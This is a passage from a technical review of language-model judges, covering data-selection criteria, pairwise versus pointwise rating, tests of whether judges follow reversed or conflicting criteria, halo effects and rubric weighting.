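The selection also has a temperature, τ, which is separate from the temperature that controls a judge's randomness. The chance of drawing a document is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its rating. At a temperature near zero, the selection takes only the highest-rated documents. At 2.0, a document rated one standard deviation above another is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to be drawn.

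| Selection by | Task average at temperature 2.0 | Task average, top-rated texts only | Topics it favored most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | Research and universities; students and schools |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 | 45.8 | Research and universities; energy and water |
| Required expertise | 46.0 | 43.9 | Research and universities; law |
| Writing style | 45.0 | 43.4 | Art and galleries; writing and books |

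Random selection scored 44.9, or 46.8 with 50% more text. Choosing by educational value therefore improved the score about as much as training on 50% more randomly selected text. At temperature 2.0, educational value was also the only criterion that beat random selection on all ten tasks.

Selecting texts for writing style barely improved the small model's test scores. The experiment measured only how well the model answered test questions after training on the selected texts, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 misjudged the writing or that style is unimportant. A person reading for pleasure has good reason to prefer the more beautiful text. The question about educational value may also have had an advantage, because it favors texts with questions and answers, the format of many of the tests.

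A text's usefulness for training also depends on the rest of the collection. When the researchers selected only the texts that required the most expertise, the average score on the commonsense tasks fell from 55.0 to 48.7. Selecting texts that required little expertise, or contained few facts, improved scores on all three of those tasks. A model needs some plain text about ordinary life, even if each piece is dull. Someone choosing the better of two articles doesn't have to consider what else is in the collection.

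The authors warn against treating the ratings as measures of literary or social value. The topic test gives another reason for caution, because selecting by facts and by expertise kept relatively few pages linked to conventionally female roles, such as seamstress and quilter. Those pages may contain fewer facts or require less expertise, but that doesn't make them worse for their readers.

Peng and colleagues later tested other criteria by training models of the same size on 30 billion tokens and reporting averages for the same ten tasks. Selecting texts by "semantic density" gave an average of 48.0, by coherence 48.3 and by consistency of style 48.7. Selecting the texts with the top overall quality score gave 49.1, higher than any specific criterion in this test.

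Peng and colleagues used a stronger judge, longer texts and a selection method that also balanced subject areas, so the scores of 48.0 and 46.2 don't show that semantic density is a better criterion than facts and trivia. Peng and colleagues probably reused the earlier models or results, because their task averages for random selection and for the four older criteria match those of Wettig and colleagues to the decimal. Comparisons among Peng and colleagues' own criteria are safer, and the differences there are small.

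The differences are also small in *Meta-rater* (2025), which tests professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Each criterion raised the average over the baseline, by between 1.48 points (professionalism) and 2.11 points (readability). Using some sensible criterion seems to matter more than which one is used, at least for small models and these kinds of tests.

### Comparing texts or scoring them one at a time

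*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists pairwise ratings as one of several ways to let a language model define quality. Much of the newer work on density, educational value and difficulty is pointwise. There are three pairwise exceptions among the studies discussed here:

- Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, used GPT-4.1-mini to compare educational texts on six criteria.
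- Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used Qwen3-30B-A3B to choose which of two worked solutions would be more valuable for training. They also scored single texts with a separate prompt.
- *Pair Difficulty Matters* includes a question about which of two texts is easier for students.

Pairwise judging doesn't have to cost more than scoring single texts, because not every pair has to be compared. Wettig and colleagues used each document in only about one pair, and their comparisons cost $2,820. Peng and colleagues scored single texts, and the first of their two main reasons was the cost of comparing every text with every other. They spent $13,858 on scores for 35,700 documents, more than Wettig and colleagues mostly because GPT-4 was more expensive.

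Garrod and colleagues also cut the number of calls to a twentieth by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of asking for repeated answers. On 500 test samples, the two methods' results differed by less than 0.03 on average.

The second reason is that a forced choice between two equally good texts means little. Peng and colleagues looked at the three documents with the highest style ratings and could hardly tell them apart. In their view, a text that is good enough should simply pass.

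When Cui and colleagues scored texts one at a time in already heavily filtered collections, the scores were too close together to separate the texts. They switched to pairwise comparisons, compared each example seven times, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model that counted a tie as half a win for each side.

Comparisons are preferable for selecting the best tenth of a collection, because they order texts even where scores are equal. But rejecting bad texts requires an absolute standard, which Bradley–Terry ratings can't provide, since the top text in a bad collection may still be bad.

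### What counts as density

Researchers use "density" for at least two different qualities. The facts question is about how many specific facts a text contains, and obscure facts count for more. Idahl and colleagues define information density as the share of a text that carries meaning instead of repeating itself. They instruct the model to look for signs such as copied passages and circular reasoning.

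The tides passages show why the definition matters. The figures passage clearly contains more facts, but neither passage repeats itself much, so they are close to a tie under the second definition. A judge that picked the figures passage under both definitions would be right under the first but have little basis for its choice under the second.

Cui and colleagues separate the two ideas. Their pointwise rubric, which they adapted from the four older criteria, has one score for efficiency (the absence of repetition and padding) and another for "Fact Density / Accuracy". But density and accuracy can conflict. Suppose the figures passage gave the rise of the water in the Bay of Fundy as 60 metres instead of 16. It would have just as many specific claims, but one would be false. The rubric doesn't specify how much the error should count against the density, so two judges could give different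 scores without either misreading it.

The plain question about facts and trivia doesn't mention accuracy. A judge could reasonably exclude false statements, or it could count every claim that looks precise. Anyone who wants dense and accurate text should ask about both, preferably in separate prompts, because Wettig and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 performed worse when it had to answer all four of their questions together.

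### Splitting up educational value

"Educational value" covers several qualities that don't always go together. Garrod and colleagues started from a version of FineWeb-Edu, where every page had already passed a filter for educational value, and asked what kind of value each page had. Their six criteria are education level, suitability for primary school, suitability for secondary school, factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure, which includes clear order, accessible language and well-chosen examples. As with the four older criteria, they trained a smaller model on the judge's verdicts to rate single texts.

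The new ratings correlated weakly with the original educational score, from 0.042 for engagement to 0.326 for suitability for secondary school. Together, the six ratings explained about 23% of the variation in the original score. However, the pages had been selected using that same score, which removed the lowest-scoring ones. Narrowing the range of scores lowers correlations, so they would probably be higher on unfiltered web pages.

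A second result suggests that the new criteria also differ from one another. The researchers kept only pages above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure. Half of the pages would pass if the three ratings always agreed, and 12.5% (0.5³) would pass if they were independent. The actual share was 16.1%, much closer to independence, so a single "educational" score would not show most of these differences.

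Ratings on the separate criteria still depend on the kind of text. The researchers rated about 15,800 other teaching materials and found that the accuracy ratings for preschool materials formed two clusters. They suggest fairy tales may be the cause, since a story about a talking wolf isn't factual, though it may still be what a preschool teacher wants.

Models trained on the selected pages did slightly better than a model trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu, which averaged 38.1% across nine tests. The model trained with the three median cutoffs averaged 39.0%. Another averaged 39.6% with a stricter cutoff for structure and looser ones for the other two, a combination the researchers had used by accident. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference of a point or less could be partly luck.

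The ratings worked less well as the sole target for training a chatbot. Garrod and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for writing teaching materials that their rating models scored highly. A separate judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 78% of the time for pedagogical quality, but only 41% of the time for following the request. With 73 test prompts, 41% is not clearly below the 50% that would indicate no change, but it is clearly below the 65% that the model reached when rewarded for matching the length, format and instruction-following of good examples. Combining the rewards gave 81% for pedagogy and 68% for following the request.

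Any proxy for "better" risks rewarding a text that doesn't do what was asked. If a teacher asks for three quiz questions and gets a lesson plan, the lesson plan can still be clear, accurate and engaging. The rating model is given only the text, not the request, so it can't penalize the mismatch.

Pointwise scales for educational value have their own score boundaries. The prompt in *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) requires a score of at least 1 if a page contains even one bit of information worth learning. Almost any readable page would qualify, including both tides passages. Asking which of two pages has more educational value avoids that boundary, but it would produce a winner even if neither page taught anything.

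### Difficulty as a merit or a description

Other things being equal, more facts and better teaching usually improve a text, but whether difficulty helps depends on the reader. Garrod and colleagues therefore use education level to describe texts and leave it out when they select for quality. Across their teaching materials, the judge's level ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the labeled education level, so they captured a real difference between texts. The ratings also had a strong negative correlation with engagement, so selecting for difficulty would tend to yield less engaging texts, at least by this judge's standards.

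Idahl and colleagues likewise record the intended audience separately from quality. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, combines their annotations into a quality score that gives educational value twice the weight of information density and leaves out the audience level. The paper describes the score as a convenient way to sort pages, and the weights don't come from human ratings.

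Other prompts treat difficulty as a merit. The rubric from Cui and colleagues rewards texts that contain advanced concepts and require prior knowledge. One of their examples is a short logic lesson based on the statement that anyone who lives in Los Angeles lives in California. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for educational value and 5 for efficiency, but 2 for expertise and 3 overall. Its explanation for the overall score mentions the lack of advanced expertise and obscure facts, although the familiar example is a strength for a student new to logic.

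Their pairwise prompt has a more limited preference for difficulty. It asks which of two worked solutions would better teach a language model to reason. It values a correct solution more if the problem is harder, but treats an incorrect one as harmful at any difficulty. Preferring harder problems makes sense for a model that can already solve the easy ones, but a teacher choosing a first example for a class would often want an easier one.

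*Pair Difficulty Matters* uses the question "Which text is easier for students to understand?" along with the instructions that the human raters received, including the role of a school teacher. This isn't simply the expertise question reversed, because long sentences and poor organization make a text harder for students without requiring any special knowledge. Such a text could lose on both ease and required expertise.

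A scale can also mix difficulty with quality by accident. The pointwise expertise scale in *Learning from the Best, Differently* mostly measures how much a reader must know, up to 5 for text that requires graduate-level knowledge, but it gives 0 to text too badly written to understand. A clear page for young children therefore scores close to gibberish, and a filter that removes low scores would discard both.

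## When the verdict does not follow the stated criterion

Some language model judges apply much the same standard whatever criterion the prompt states. Researchers test for this failure by changing the criterion while keeping the text the same, or by damaging one quality of a text and checking which scores fall.

### Reversing the criterion

A response that meets a criterion should fail the opposite criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which includes criteria written by clinicians. They took responses from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed each response against both versions. Its verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

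When the judge gave the same verdict under both versions of a criterion, that verdict was usually "violated". For Gemma's responses, the judge answered "violated" under both versions 824 times and "satisfied" under both 8 times. For Llama's, the counts were 646 and 31. These counts suggest a general leaning toward "violated" rather than the fixed verdict on each response that the earlier figures suggest. Some of the double violations may be correct. If "gives the correct dose" becomes "gives an incorrect dose", a response that mentions no dose violates both. The researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but a criterion can look reversed without being an exact negation.

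For Gemma's responses, the judge answered "satisfied" 133 times under one version of the criteria and 51 times under the other. If the two verdicts on each response were independent, they would differ for about 170 of the 1,000 responses, and they actually differed for 168. For Llama's responses, the expected number was 327 and the actual number was 322. A judge that applied the reversed criterion correctly would change its verdict more often than chance, and a judge that favored or rejected each response regardless of the criterion would change it less often. This judge did neither, unless the two tendencies canceled out. Its verdict changed more often for Llama's responses because it answered "satisfied" more often, so the higher rate isn't evidence that it followed the criterion more closely.

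The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed fixed. Mistral-7B wrote 493 usable pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B told them apart correctly in 37.7% of pairs, got them backwards in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Either the judge was too weak for the task or many of the responses didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as they were meant to. The experiment also ran at temperature 1 and didn't measure how often the judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs. It shows that a small pointwise judge can fail badly at following a criterion, but it is poor evidence about large current models or pairwise verdicts.

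Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the verdicts from the criterion, without the response. Balanced accuracy, which counts both verdicts equally, was between 80% and 88%. They treat this as a warning that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict. But most responses fail a demanding criterion, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion.

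### Asking for the better text and the worse one

In pairwise judging, reversing the criterion takes a single word. Let p be the probability that the judge picks text A when the question is "which is better?", and q the probability that it picks A when the question is "which is worse?". If ties are not allowed, calling A worse amounts to calling B better, which has probability 1 − p. A judge that follows the question should therefore satisfy

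p + q = 1.

A judge that overlooks the word "worse" gives the same answer to both questions, so its sum is 2p. With p = 0.9, that is 1.8. Suppose instead that the judge overlooks the word on a share m of occasions. Then q = (1 − m)(1 − p) + mp, and

p + q − 1 = m(2p − 1).

At p = 0.9, a sum of 1.08 means that the judge overlooked the word 10% of the time. At p = 0.5, the sum is 1 however often the judge overlooks the word, so the fault can't be detected from very close pairs. Averaging the sum over many pairs can also hide the fault, because the labels A and B are arbitrary and the sum is too high on some pairs and too low on others. The relevant measure is therefore the absolute deviation from 1 on each pair, and repeated prompts are needed to show how large a deviation noise alone would produce.

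Position bias can make a good judge fail this test. Suppose A is ahead by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the first position adds a bonus of 1, whichever question is asked. With A first, p is sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82 and q is sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, so they sum to 1.44. With A second, p is 0.38 and q is 0.18, so they sum to 0.56. Averaging the two orders gives p = 0.60 and q = 0.40, and the sum is 1 again.

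In a related test, Ahn and Yin (*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, 2025) gave language models a question with several candidate answers and asked which were correct, then which were incorrect. The models often contradicted themselves. This task requires the same step of applying one judgment in two directions, though it isn't a comparison, since every candidate could be correct.

Newer judges also have trouble with reversed score scales. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the grades, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted the resulting scores back, measured their disagreement with scores from the normal scale, and subtracted the disagreement between two identical runs. The remaining disagreement exceeded 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

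On a standard set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 lost 4 points and Gemma 4 31B lost 17, although Gemma repeated its scores 98% of the time. Gemma was also almost perfectly stable when JudgeSense reworded the preference question, but that stability didn't extend to an unusual instruction, perhaps because familiar wordings all produce the same habitual response. The measure counts a shift of one point the same as a complete reversal, so it doesn't show how often a judge treated the wrong end of the scale as good. A pairwise judge that answers with a letter avoids this particular problem.

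### Scores that should come apart

A judge with one fixed standard lacks what measurement theory calls discriminant validity. A measure has discriminant validity if it separates the quality it is supposed to measure from other qualities. If one text is well organized but false and another is true but disorganized, scores for coherence and accuracy should rank them differently. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that early work mostly tested convergent validity, which is whether a judge's scores correlate with an accepted measure, usually human ratings. A judge can pass that test without discriminant validity, because good texts tend to be good in several ways, so a score for general quality will correlate with human ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance.

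Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested discriminant validity by damaging texts. They started with 1,000 texts, used GPT-4 to make 18 altered versions of each, and scored the originals and altered versions on 11 criteria. Each alteration targeted one quality, and 40 human annotators helped check which criteria it should affect for a sample.

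One alteration made a summary contradict its source. In an example about buying a tablet, the altered summary says a friend recommended Apple when he had advised against it. GPT-3.5 lowered the average score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, as it should. But it also lowered grammaticality by 2.78 points and simplicity by 2.54, though a false sentence can be simple and grammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality by 3.65 points and coherence by 1.16, while putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered coherence by only 0.15.

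GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for judging, was worst at both. All three models are old, and they scored each text separately rather than choosing between two.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven judges with subtler edits. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the style. Others changed the claim, for example from saying that a method may work in one river basin to saying that it works in all basins. Human annotators decided which way each edit moved the correct verdict. The researchers asked the judges for graded scores and set the cutoffs themselves to compare judges at similar levels of stability. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but it changed after only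 31.9% of the relevant ones.

Judges detected exaggeration more often when a claim covered more cases than when it only sounded more certain. The difference was 12 percentage points, and it went in the same direction for all seven judges. GPT-3.5 reacted too much to contradictions, and the newer judges reacted too little to exaggeration. One explanation for both results is that judges respond to how conspicuous a flaw is, and only partly to whether the criterion covers it. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

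People also let an overall impression affect their ratings of separate qualities (the halo effect), so any claim that a judge confuses criteria should be checked against human raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Halo means that the scores for separate qualities agree more than the real differences between essays can explain. A first comparison, which used two different scoring systems, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters. When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same scoring system, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters.

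Asking about each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect. This change is easy to make, and Wettig and colleagues also got worse results when GPT-3.5 answered all four of their questions together. But low correlations between criteria don't prove that a judge separates them well, because random verdicts would also be uncorrelated.

### What a definition adds

Defining criteria in more detail may not stop a model from confusing them. Hu and colleagues described each criterion in five ways, from its name alone to a detailed definition with a description of every score. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same under all five. Even with an empty criterion, it penalized grammatical errors and contradictions. They conclude that the model relies mainly on its own understanding of the term.

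Definitions still had some effect. Scores for different criteria were more alike when the descriptions were shorter, and a definition helped with unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". The human annotators relied more on the definitions. With detailed definitions, their judgments of which criteria an alteration should affect matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time, the highest rate for any type of description.

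Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompts with perplexity, a measure that uses no prompt. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens, so if every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent, conventional writing usually has low perplexity. The researchers calculated how well each method's scores correlated with human ratings on 34 criteria across eight datasets.

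| Judge | Perplexity, no prompt | "Quality" only | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not measured | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

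For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.054, and adding a definition and a description of each score raised it by another 0.001. The smaller Llama and Mistral models gained more from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it. On criteria about the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. Perplexity does not take the criterion into account, so a judge's agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that it followed its instructions.

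The definition mattered for some criteria, although the averages don't show it. On one set of stories, with unusual criteria such as how well a story relates to its prompt, the correlation was 0.27 with the name alone and 0.34 with the full rubric. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.49 with the general quality prompt to 0.75 with the name and 0.93 with the full rubric. These results agree with those of Hu and colleagues. A definition helps most when the intended meaning of the term differs from the one the judge usually applies.

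With newer models, more detailed prompts can change verdicts without making them more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether answers to questions were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed how often they were right. A change in leniency should affect pairwise verdicts less, as with the stricter paraphrase discussed earlier. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed criteria made scores for chatbot conversations more consistent. Neither result establishes whether current judges follow a definition or their own idea of the term, because a judge can apply the wrong standard more consistently.

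Whether judges follow the stated definition affects how scores can be compared between studies. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at the prompts researchers had used to have judges rate the fluency of the same set of summaries. One prompt defined fluency by grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. Another reused the definition written for human raters but labeled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A third gave no definition. These prompts are nearly paraphrases if judges rely on the word "fluency", but the scores measure slightly different things if judges follow the definitions.

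### Telling a judge to ignore something

Prompts often tell a judge to disregard length, language or the order of the texts, but a study of language bias by Zhou and colleagues shows that such an instruction can fail. Their prompt tells the judge not to consider the language of an answer. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The researchers compared the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct with its accuracy when the other answer was correct.

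For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second favors English by 20 points. When the question was in English, most of the seven judges favored the English answer. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, almost always favored the language of the question.

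Zhou and colleagues also tested whether perplexity explains the bias, since English text is usually more predictable to these models. For M-Prometheus, lower perplexity went with a stronger preference, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The language still affected the preference when perplexity was equal, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

The experiment always included the instruction, which may therefore have reduced the bias without removing it. A fair test would use the same pairs with and without the sentence about language. Hu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in the prompt to rely only on the stated criterion, but the improvement was slight and unstable. They also had the model list problems before scoring, check its own work, and read the definitions of the other criteria. None of these methods made a consistently large difference.

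Controlling the comparison is safer. Wettig and colleagues used snippets of the same length in each pair and showed the model each pair in both orders, so neither length nor a constant position bias could decide the result. Language is harder to control because translating one of the texts may change its quality. If the languages must differ, swapping them between the better and the worse text, as Zhou and colleagues did, at least shows how large the bias is.

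### Working out what a verdict rests on

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, infer what standard a judge actually uses from its overall verdicts and the reasons it gives for them. The judge chooses the better of two essays, then names in its own words the qualities on which the winner is ahead. Another model groups similar phrases, so that "range of words" and "rich vocabulary" would count as one quality.

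A statistical model then gives each essay a score on every quality. If Δ_k is the first essay's lead on quality k and β is the position bias,

P(first essay wins) = sigmoid(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K + β).

A second formula covers the reasons. If the first essay won,

P(judge mentions quality k) = sigmoid(Δ_k + γ_k),

where γ_k is the judge's general tendency to mention that quality. If the second essay won, Δ_k changes sign. Suppose the first essay leads by 1.0 on organization and trails by 0.4 on vocabulary, with no position bias. The sum is 0.6, so it wins with a probability of 0.65. If it wins and γ is −1 for both qualities, the judge mentions organization with a probability of 0.50 and vocabulary with a probability of 0.20.

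Arnaudo and colleagues tried this with four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used 100 essays by English learners and 100 persuasive essays by school students, with 2,000 comparisons per set. For the learners' essays, the qualities shared by at least three judges concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organization. For the persuasive essays, all four judges mentioned control of the thesis, organization, development of the argument and control of sentences. The judges' standards therefore varied with the material and with how the prompt described it.

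The spread of scores on a quality indicates how much that quality contributed to the verdicts. Control of the thesis had nearly the same spread for all four judges, between 0.94 and 1.01, but the spread for control of sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The spread depends on how much the essays vary as well as on the judge's priorities. If every essay had perfect spelling, the spread for spelling would be near zero even if the judge cared about it a great deal.

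The total scores are more trustworthy than the way the model divides them among qualities. Their rank correlations with human scores were 0.89 to 0.92 for the learners' essays and 0.77 to 0.86 for the persuasive ones, and the model also predicted verdicts it hadn't been fitted to. A verdict depends only on the total, so the model relies on the judge's stated reasons to divide that total among qualities. The model's predictions of those reasons were only 3% to 23% better than assuming that a judge mentions each quality at a fixed rate. The judge also gives its reasons after the verdict, so they may justify the verdict without having caused it. A judge that favored long essays would probably not list length, especially since the prompt rules length out as a reason.

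*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates judges' preferences without using their stated reasons. It extracts features that distinguish two responses and estimates, for both model judges and people, how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length and the other features held constant. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing had an estimated effect on the win rate that was about six percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than for people. The criterion "Which response is better?" neither requires nor rules out such a preference, so a user who disagrees with it would have to state a narrower criterion and then check that the verdicts change.

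## Stricter standards, several criteria and conflicts between them

A user who wants mistakes to count for more can tell the judge to apply its criterion strictly. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used a standard rubric and two alternatives:

- **Standard:** choose the better or correct response.
- **Strict:** a response with any material error, either in its facts or in following the instructions, should lose.
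- **Evidence-first:** check factual support and compliance with the instructions, then choose the better or correct response.

In one example, the prompt asks for an eight-character password. Response A has ten characters and response B has eight, so B should win under all three rubrics. The strict rubric makes a difference when the response with the mistake is better in other ways. Under the standard rubric, a judge might forgive one wrong figure in an otherwise better passage about tides, but not under the strict one. If both passages contain a material error, the strict rubric doesn't help, because both should lose and the judge still has to pick one.

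The evidence-first rubric changes the procedure but not the standard, so ideally it would reverse only mistaken verdicts. The judges in this experiment had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out evidence before choosing. A prompt that asks for written evidence might have a larger effect.

Five open-weight judges compared the two answers in each of 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, and 200 pairs from LLMEval², a collection of answers to varied questions. Each judge compared every pair under all three rubrics and in both orders, which gave six conditions per judge and 30 verdicts per pair.

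These verdicts could show whether a stricter rubric reverses more choices than swapping the texts does, but Ba and colleagues don't report a flip rate for each condition. Their aim was to estimate how far to trust the majority vote of a panel of judges. They fitted this model to the verdict probabilities:

log-odds that A wins = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise.

Here q_i is the panel's preference for text A on pair i, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to that preference, and b_j is the judge's general lean toward A. δ_c is the shift that condition c causes for all judges, and κ_jc is the extra shift for judge j. Suppose a condition shifts the log-odds by −0.5. On a close pair with log-odds of 0.3, the probability that the judge chooses A falls from 0.57 to 0.45, which reverses the verdict. On a clear pair with log-odds of 3, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.92.

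A constant shift describes position bias well but strictness poorly. A strict rubric should favor whichever text lacks the error, which is sometimes A and sometimes B. Because the labels are arbitrary, these effects largely cancel out in δ_c, and the model treats them as noise. The sensitivity score that Ba and colleagues calculate from the shifts therefore can't show which verdicts the strict rubric changed.

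Their complete risk score, which combines sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty, did help find mistakes. The panel's majority vote was wrong on 37% of the LLMBar test pairs, but on only 24% of the half with the lowest risk. For LLMEval² the error rate fell from 21% to 16%, though each test run had only 40 pairs. Neither improvement can be credited to the rubric changes alone, and it is still unknown how often a stricter rubric reverses pairwise verdicts.

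### Why a list of criteria may not determine a winner

The strict rubric includes a rule about priorities, because one material error outweighs any number of strengths. Many rubrics list several criteria without such a rule. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate the problem with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?". Response A describes walking and taking the bus and compares them. Response B briefly recommends one option. Each response meets two of the four criteria:

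| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Under the second, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.70. The list of criteria is compatible with both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes which criteria each response meets.

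In general, let x_k be 1 if only A meets criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. With weights w_k that add up to 1, A's lead is

w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_K x_K.

A rubric determines a winner if the same text scores higher under every weighting the rubric allows. If the rubric allows any positive weights, the winner must be at least as good as the other text on every criterion and better on at least one. Such a text is said to dominate the other. If each text is better on some criterion, the pair is called a conflict.

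A user can settle some conflicts without choosing exact weights. Suppose the user specifies only that each of four criteria has a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. A text that is ahead on three criteria and behind on one wins by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A text that is ahead on two, behind on one and equal on the fourth might lead by only 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so that pair stays undecided.

Pan and colleagues applied these limits to HUMAINE, a collection of 30,425 comparisons in which people rated two AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0% of the comparisons, and the weight limits raised this to 80.5%. Where the person had named a winner, the result contradicted that choice in 0.9% of the cases decided by dominance and 3.9% of those added by the limits. Most comparisons therefore needed no weights, at least with these criteria, though that share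 may be lower for raters with a weaker halo effect.

### Judges that choose a winner anyway

A judge can still answer "A" or "B" when the criteria conflict and it is given no weights for them. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the additional premise behind its choice. They built a pairwise test for it, TradeoffBench, from simple generated tasks such as "Which number is larger: 66 or 11?". A program checks each response on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and whether it includes a required word.

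In the main experiment, the judge received only a list of five results, not the responses themselves. In the list "same, A only, same, B only, same", for example, only A is complete and only B is short enough. The prompt instructed the judge to choose a response if it dominates the other and to answer "equal" if all five results are "same". If each response has an advantage, the judge should answer "underdetermined", without inferring weights or counting which response meets more criteria.

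Six judges without reasoning applied the rule perfectly to the 2,566 pairs with a dominant response and the 289 equal pairs, but all six chose winners on some of the 1,345 conflicts (second column). The last column gives the share of conflicts on which the judge chose the same response again after A and B swapped places.

| Judge | Chose a winner despite the conflict | Chose the same winner in both orders |
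|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 9% | 0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10% | 8% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 18% | 5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 5% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81% | 13% |

Most of these choices depended on position. The six judges made 2,233 unsupported choices in the original order, and they picked the same response after the swap in only 577 of those cases. On 57% of the conflicts, GLM-4 9B picked whichever response came first, in both orders. Mistral Small chose a winner only when the response that met more criteria was labeled A, so it never chose the same response in both orders.

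All 577 choices that stayed the same in both orders favored the response that met more criteria, although the prompt had ruled out counting criteria. When the two responses met the same number, no judge chose the same response in both orders. Counting is reasonable if the user considers the criteria equally important. Otherwise it can give absurd results, such as favoring a wrong answer that is complete, short and well formatted and includes the required word over a correct answer that fails on those four points.

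The conflicts were even less visible when an ordinary prompt gave the judges the two responses and the five criteria and asked which response was better overall. The judges could answer "tie", but they chose a winner in 97% to 100% of the hardest 849 conflicts. This broke no rule, because the prompt didn't tell them to withhold a verdict. But the user would receive a definite answer that depends on how the criteria were weighted, and nobody had chosen those weights.

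Pan and colleagues used a separate set of 895 conflicts to test whether each of six judges applied the same unstated weights to every pair. For each judge, they found no single set of weights that reproduced all of its choices. To make one set fit, they had to discard between 13% and 32% of the choices. Position bias probably explains much of this, since Phi-4 had both the highest share of choices that didn't fit and the highest sensitivity to position.

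### What reasoning can and cannot settle

Reasoning before the verdict almost eliminated the rule violations. Pan and colleagues tested three judges on every possible list of five results, in both orders and in three formats. With reasoning on, the judges chose a winner in 2 of 9,720 verdicts on lists with a conflict. With reasoning off, they chose one in 2,075, or 21%. The judges also answered correctly on every list without a conflict when reasoning was on, so they weren't just declining to choose a winner every time.

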